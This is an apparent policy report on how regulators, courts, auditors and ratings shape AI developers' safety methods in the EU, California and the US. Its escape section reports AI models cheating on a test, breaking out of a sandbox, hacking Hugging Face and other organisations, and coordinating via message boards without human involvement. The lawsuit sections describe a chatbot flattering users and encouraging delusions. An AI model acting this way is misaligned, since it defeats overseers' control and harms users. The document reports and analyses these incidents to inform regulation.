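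The EU AI Office has struggled to hire technical staff, and pay is only one reason. In 2025 it advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Recruits also had to be EU citizens, and hiring took so long that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the head of AI safety was appointed only in December 2025. The post had been empty since the office opened in June 2024.

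The office has since filled another important gap. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His work will include model testing and evaluation. The office can also consult the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Commission, the panel's tasks include advising on evaluation methods and alerting the office to systemic risks. Its members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several people whose job is testing frontier models.

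The panel can probably recognise a weak biology test as well as any official body. But most of its members have full-time jobs at universities, so they can more easily advise on a difficult case than read every model report. They held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026. They first met in person on 23 November, at what the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* calls their second regular meeting.

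Britain has the opposite problem, because staff at its AI Security Institute can tell a developer that a test is weak but can't fine the developer for using it. The institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and can hire people of nearly any nationality. The Code's drafters noted that it had recruited leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although it had no regulation to enforce. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

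In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes, while the attorney general enforces SB 53. The emergency office has begun to gain some AI expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, now works there. One specialist can help the office ask better questions, but would struggle to rerun the tests of several frontier developers.

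### From the July escape to the first requests

The Commission's powers took effect around the time that two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026 while trying to cheat on the test. Stan recounts that they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's production systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI staff later said the models had coordinated with one another through message boards, without human involvement.

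On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Two days later the Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists the Commission's main powers as demanding documents, obtaining access to models for evaluation, requiring a developer to reduce a risk, and imposing fines. The Commission can also interview a company's staff and restrict a model's access to the European market. The Commission's AI Office therefore has the legal powers it needs to check a test, but it also needs enough staff to use them.

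Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use the powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to focus its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models. She also warned against ignoring biological risks just because no visible incident had drawn attention to them.

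The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the requests were less simple than their title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative, and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

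In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. External evaluation is more relevant to the choice between methods, because a developer that has to explain what outside evaluators were allowed to test has a reason to let them test more.

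OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the escapes. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of the Euronews story *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Euronews presented the resulting inquiry as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

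### Whether the Commission has judged any method

The AI Office's rejection of the voluntary documents is the closest it has publicly come to judging a developer's work inadequate. That decision concerned how much the companies had explained and doesn't show that the office found a test or safeguard too weak. A developer could respond by explaining the same method at greater length. To encourage the controlled trial, an official would have to say that the question list was not enough, however well documented.

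This doesn't necessarily show weakness. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it should read a developer's reasons for using a method before condemning it. The requests may also have changed what developers do. If an official asks why no outside evaluator tested a model for biological risks, the developer may have one test its next release without anyone announcing it.

The formal investigations may not settle much about methods either, because the AI Act exempts research activities. Lawyers argued in October that this exemption covered both incidents because they happened during testing. But Virkkunen said on 9 October that Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment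 during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still question whether a developer had evaluated a released model well enough, but it would have much less say over how safely the developer ran its tests.

The Commission could also discourage thorough testing if it penalises escapes but never objects to weak tests. An agent is most likely to break out when its developer gives it hacking tools and a difficult task, and a thorough cybersecurity test involves both. A developer that only asks its model multiple-choice questions about hacking runs far less risk of an escape, and would therefore face less legal risk. The Commission could avoid this problem by examining both containment and test quality, and its questions about external evaluation suggest that it may.

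### Why SB 53 did not cover the escape

California's law was in force in July, but the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The threshold depends largely on harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that developers generally have 15 days to report unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, if this leads to injuries or damages. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An agent can therefore escape and break into another company, revealing a serious weakness in its developer's methods, without the developer having to report it.

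A threshold based on harm spares the state from reading about every minor malfunction. But it excludes near misses, which are the most useful evidence because they are much more common than disasters. It is like investigating plane crashes but not engine failures that the pilots survived. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the state should have adopted the original bill. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have given officials more grounds to act, although they would still have had to show which precautions were reasonable.

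In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law the company had once opposed. It made two proposals that address what went wrong in July. Developers would have to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

On a favourable reading, OpenAI learned from the escape and wants every developer to take the same precautions. It said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research. A company that takes such precautions alone may fall behind less careful competitors, so it has a legitimate reason to want a rule that covers everyone.

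The other reading is that OpenAI wants to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirements could create a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often can't. SB 53's revenue threshold spares the smallest companies its heaviest duties, so the objection is weaker for them, but it would be stronger if legislators lowered the threshold.

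Kimura thought both readings could be true, which seems right. The motive is the one in the economic models, to raise rivals' costs, and it can still produce a useful rule. Whether it does here depends on how good the monitoring is. A system that detects an escape a week after it happens could satisfy a law that merely requires monitoring, so officials would again need to know what good monitoring looks like.

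Federal officials have turned to a more general law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The FTC is using the same power over unfair or deceptive practices that once strengthened privacy officers' position. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned that it might change how it designs its models. The FTC could therefore influence safety methods without an AI-specific duty, but it has not said what it considers adequate.

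### Trusting developers and then checking

The Carnegie report, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Because developers have much of the relevant expertise, the state trusts them to choose their own risk management practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check what the developers say. Ziosi and the other contributors see this as a way out of a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. A law that generates evidence now can help legislators write better rules later.

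This is a reasonable defence of an open-ended law at an early stage. It makes SB 53 partly a way to gather information, which can succeed even if no developer improves its methods in the first year. But the verification has to work, because developers that expect nobody to check have little reason to disclose evidence that makes them look bad, and legislators would then base the next law on a misleading record. The July escape is a discouraging example, since OpenAI did not have to report it through the state's main channel for learning about incidents.

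The contributors say that California will still need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be, which could greatly affect their methods. Officials would have almost nothing to verify if they accepted a promise of "appropriate" evaluations, but they could compare developers' answers if they asked each one to name its biology tests and say what result would delay a release.

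Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject. Besides Chen's move to the emergency office, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have this expertise, and how easily a developer can hire someone who might otherwise have worked for a regulator. They don't discredit the report, which calls for more checking of both companies.

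### Outside auditors

Private auditors could supply some of the expertise that governments lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent specialists use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. It argues that published documents aren't enough to verify these claims, because many important details have to stay secret and take an expert to interpret. With auditors, the public also wouldn't have to depend entirely on governments for technical skill.

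The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they rely on it less, see more confidential material and examine the whole company as well as individual models. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

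Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming that a developer ran the tests it selected, which answers the worry about Illinois's yearly audit. An auditor could then say that the 300 biology questions are a poor test and that the developer should run the trial. Findings would expire when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major model update.

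The most obvious objection is that developers would pay the auditors, so an auditor who demands a $2 million trial may lose the contract to one who accepts the question list. The small number of developers makes this worse. An accounting firm with a thousand clients loses little income if it offends one of them, but an AI auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income. The Nimrod's independent adviser shows how undemanding such a reviewer can become.

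Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund from which a public body hires and assigns the auditors. A developer could then no longer withdraw an auditor's contract, though it could still make the auditor's work harder by delaying access.

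The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Some public officials would therefore still have to understand the methods well enough to recognise a lenient audit. Overseeing auditors would take fewer people than examining every model directly, because officials could check a sample of audits in depth.

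Finding enough auditors will be difficult. According to Lawfare, the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how independent and how qualified external evaluators under the Code should be. Requirements that are too lax would let developers choose undemanding evaluators, while requirements that are too strict would let more developers avoid outside testing by saying that they searched and found nobody qualified.

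## Lawsuits and public ratings of AI developers

Injured users, state attorneys general and rating organisations can pressure AI developers without a safety regulator. So far, the lawsuits mostly give OpenAI reasons to add safeguards and warnings for vulnerable ChatGPT users, and some give it more reason to be careful about wording than about testing. The best-known public rating gives much of its credit for disclosure. Neither lawsuits nor ratings have clearly led a developer to adopt a stronger test for catastrophic risk.

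### What the plaintiffs say a careful developer would have done

Most of the suits concern people who confided in ChatGPT. On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven of them in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or too ready to flatter and agree with users. This allegation implies that a careful developer would have heeded the warnings and delayed the release.

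The claims in *Lines v. OpenAI*, a mid-2026 case, are more detailed. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, says that GPT-4o encouraged his religious delusions and then a suicide attempt. His lawyers argue in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* that a reasonable company would have tested the model thoroughly before release, put users' safety first in the model's design, made ChatGPT stop conversations about suicide, and warned users that they could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

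The lawyers allege that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week so it could launch the model the day before a Google event. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, and one person involved said the testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. This part of the case gives developers a reason to test for longer, but longer testing isn't necessarily better, since a developer could spend six months on the list of 300 biology questions.

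The lawyers argue that a hard stop was feasible because OpenAI already made ChatGPT refuse requests that might infringe copyright. A court can more easily blame a company for not using a safeguard it already had than for not inventing one, much as the tug owners lost their case because radios were cheap and available. But stopping the conversation may not be the best way to help a suicidal person, who might then have nobody to talk to. A developer that fears lawsuits may choose the safeguard that is easiest to explain to a jury over the one that works best.

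Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. Much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns marketing. It alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, and ran advertisements that did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI could respond to these allegations by making ChatGPT more reliable, but changing the advertisements would be far cheaper. The state also accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT carelessly, and new advertisements would not address that claim. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

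Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states filed separately but share the same lawyers and used large identical passages. The courts will therefore hear fewer independent views of reasonable care than there are suits.

OpenAI's defence in another case shows how a lawsuit can reward a developer for knowing less. A woman sued the company in Florida over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The defence may be valid, but a developer with a better system for spotting dangerous conversations would have more trouble arguing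 that it could not have known.

Lines's lawyers cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this law, having little control over its own model could help a developer in court.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families' cases were before a San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, and that it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. Developers therefore face a growing number of accusations without a ruling on how much care they owe these users.

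### Whether the suits changed ChatGPT

OpenAI announced several relevant changes in 2025. The order of events makes it difficult to credit the lawsuits with all of them.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 March | OpenAI published research linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness |
| 29 April | OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" |
| 26 August | The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI; the company acknowledged the same day that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations |
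| 29 September | OpenAI introduced parental controls |
| 27 October | OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT to recognise distress better |
| 6 November | The two legal groups filed their seven suits |

None of these suits can explain the April admission, which came before them and after users had complained publicly about the model's flattery. The seven suits can't explain the October update either, because they were filed ten days after it. The Raine case could explain both the parental controls and the October update. But so could news coverage of the death, which appeared at the same time as coverage of the suit, or OpenAI's study of emotional use, which had been under way since at least March.

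Lines's lawyers say that OpenAI waited several months before acting on its March research. If that is right, the company's earlier plans were not enough by themselves, and the Raine suit or the publicity around it probably sped up the work. People outside OpenAI cannot easily separate the effect of the suit from that of the publicity, because a lawsuit over a child's death attracts news coverage.

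These changes improved safety methods somewhat, since recognising distress over a long conversation is harder than blocking a few words. But the harm they address has identifiable victims, whose families have the chat records. The victims of an engineered disease would have no such records, so the pressure on developers would be much weaker.

### Tests and repairs as evidence

A developer's own research can help the people suing it. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Lines's lawyers applied these percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to argue that OpenAI knew how many people were at risk. They put the first group at about 800,000 people, but 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. The second group comes to 1.2 million.

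The lawyers also used a test in which OpenAI's expert evaluators found that some ChatGPT models behaved as the company wanted in only 27% of challenging conversations about mental health. These models were newer than GPT-4o, which Lines had used when he attempted suicide, but his lawyers inferred that GPT-4o had probably gone wrong about 73% of the time.

This could discourage rigorous testing, since the score was low partly because OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations. An easier set would have produced a higher score and a less damaging exhibit, but OpenAI would have learned less about its model.

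A developer can face legal claims over risks it failed to test for, as well as over what its tests found. The same lawyers accuse OpenAI of never having studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the March research, and of not testing robustly for risks to people with mental illness.

Which risk matters more depends largely on how the developer responds to a bad result. If the controlled trial with novices reveals a danger, it is good evidence of reasonable care when the developer fixes the problem, but evidence that the developer knew of the danger when it releases the model anyway. Lines is seeking punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, alleging that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety. A developer that never ran the trial is less exposed to that accusation.

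The fear of creating evidence probably discourages new methods most, though these are what an open-ended duty is supposed to encourage. The first developer to test a new method risks an awkward result and gains little protection, because following industry custom is already fairly safe.

A developer could have its lawyers commission sensitive tests to try to keep the results confidential, but fewer engineers might then see them. Legislators could also bar the use of some results in court, as American states do with many hospital peer-review records so that doctors will discuss mistakes openly. That would encourage candour but hurt victims who need those results to prove their case.

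Repairs raise a similar problem. On 30 October 2025, three days after OpenAI announced its update, ChatGPT refused to play a divine being when Lines asked it to. His lawyers argue that this shows OpenAI already had the tools to prevent such role-play. In California, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, because the rule is meant to avoid punishing people for making things safer. But the state's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability, which Lines also claims. The court thought that a mass manufacturer would fix a defect anyway, since leaving it in place would bring many more lawsuits. That reasoning fits a chatbot with 800 million users, but not a danger that would cause one enormous catastrophe.

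### A European defence that depends on published knowledge

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may reward newer methods more directly. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. People can claim compensation for death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product without proving negligence. If a company fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This makes it risky to hide a bad test result, but a company that never ran the test has no result to disclose.

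A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own knowledge is not the test. In a 1997 case on the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. As an example, an adviser to the court contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one published in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

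Suppose a university group publishes its controlled trial in a leading journal, and the trial would have revealed the danger in a developer's model. The developer can't then claim that the danger was undiscoverable, even if all its competitors also relied on the question list. This makes the defence closer to the Code of Practice's "state of the art" than to its "best practice".

The relevant period also includes the time a product remains within the manufacturer's control. A frontier developer usually runs its models on its own servers and keeps updating them, so a method published after launch could count too. Like Measure 7.6 of the Code, that would give the developer a reason to keep following the research.

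Under the directive, victims must still prove that the model caused their injury, although courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The directive also does nothing about developers that are too poor to pay for a catastrophe. Member states can remove the defence for some kinds of products, making developers liable even for defects that nobody could have found.

### Shields for developers that publish a framework

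An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for critical harms, such as mass deaths, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois act that became law in July 2026 instead preserves remedies under other laws.

A shield like this would mostly reward developers for publishing a document. A developer that published a document with little detail and used the question list would get the same protection as one that published a detailed document and ran the trial, so liability would give the first developer almost no reason to switch.

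The exception for recklessness could make matters worse. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, and a developer would learn of the risk by running the trial. A developer that ran only the question list and passed could say it did not know of the risk.

An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence in injury suits if they held a certificate from a state-approved private body. This would have rewarded better methods if the certifiers required them. But developers would have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, which is also a problem with proposals for private auditors.

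### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades leading AI developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. It hopes that making developers comparable will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades.

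One indicator covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities. The grading sheet lists each company's published methods beside the Code's requirement that elicitation be at least state of the art. Meta, for example, reported giving its model up to 30 attempts at hacking problems and using versions that refuse fewer requests in its biological and chemical tests. For DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, the only entry is "Not Mentioned".

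But the indicator assesses "how clearly a company explains its elicitation strategy", not how well the strategy works. A developer that allows its model 100 attempts and publishes nothing would look worse than one that allows 10 and describes them carefully. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful.

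Another indicator covers controlled trials like the one in the biology example. The Index found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review, although Google DeepMind's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro included preliminary results from an outside laboratory's trial. A reviewer called this gap "a big threat vector". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still shared the top grade for risk assessment, a C+.

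The overall grades were low as well. The December column comes from the previous edition, which covered eight companies, as Cumming (2025) announced.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score (A+ is 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | 0.87 |
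| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI scored 0.02 points below a C+, although one passage in the Index lists its grade as a C+. Such small differences mean little when seven reviewers choose their own weights. Larger gaps are more informative. Mistral came last although it has signed the Code, so signing alone evidently does little to impress the reviewers.

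The experts grade against fixed standards, not on a curve, so even Anthropic, the leader, has plenty of room to improve on its C+.

### Whether a poor grade changes anything

Meta and xAI appear to have improved on elicitation. The Future of Life Institute found nothing from either company on the subject in its December edition, and by July both had reported some methods. However, xAI's methods came from a model card dated 17 November 2025, two weeks before the December grades. Meta's came with a new model, after SB 53 had begun requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so the law explains Meta's disclosure at least as well as the grade does.

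Meta rose from sixth to fourth overall, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and did not return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. A company that expects a poor grade can stop cooperating, and the institute has no power to make it answer.

The research organisation FAR.AI makes the clearest claim that an outside test changed a developer's practice. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it says its tests of GPT-5 and its benchmark on harmful persuasion led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. FAR.AI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because it gave the companies specific failures to correct, which a letter grade does not. The improvement may not have lasted at Google, since Gemini did worse in FAR.AI's later persuasion tests.

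Other organisations rate the models themselves, which avoids rewarding good descriptions of weak tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 and describes it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index scores how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a developer can't do well by making its model refuse everything. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also describes direct tests of safeguards, and sets a minimum standard based on defences that other developers already use. This standard can push weak developers to catch up, but it doesn't require anything new of the leaders.

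These ratings are weak evidence of how well developers look for danger. A model may refuse every test question about biological weapons even though its developer has never run the trial and doesn't know what the model could do without its safeguards. Developers can also train their models to do well on public evaluations. The crash-test institute dealt with a similar problem by changing its tests when most cars passed, but AI models improve much faster than cars.

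Ratings and lawsuits can also give developers conflicting incentives about what to publish. The Index's reviewers want companies to publish measurable thresholds and describe their safeguards in detail. Florida's suit and California's suit over the July escape both use OpenAI's public safety assurances against it. A developer's lawyers may therefore advise it to remove statements that would have raised its grade.

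### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks let a developer lower its standards in response to weaker competitors, although comparison is meant to pull weak developers up to the level of strong ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for replacing its promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

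The reviewers said Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pause commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose a developer's safeguards would stop 100 criminals a year from getting help with cyberattacks. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 90 of the 100 switch to it, the first developer's safeguards stop only 10, but they cost just as much and may still annoy legitimate customers. Similar reasoning underlies the Code's security exemption for models weaker than one that anyone can download.

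But the argument assumes that the rival's conduct is fixed. If the rival has a similar clause, each company can cite the other's relaxation to justify its own, and the reviewers warned of a race to the bottom. The clause also gives a developer less reason to find a cheaper or more effective safeguard, because the developer can wait for a competitor to lower the standard.

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause. Before relaxing a requirement, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders can challenge it, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the other conditions.
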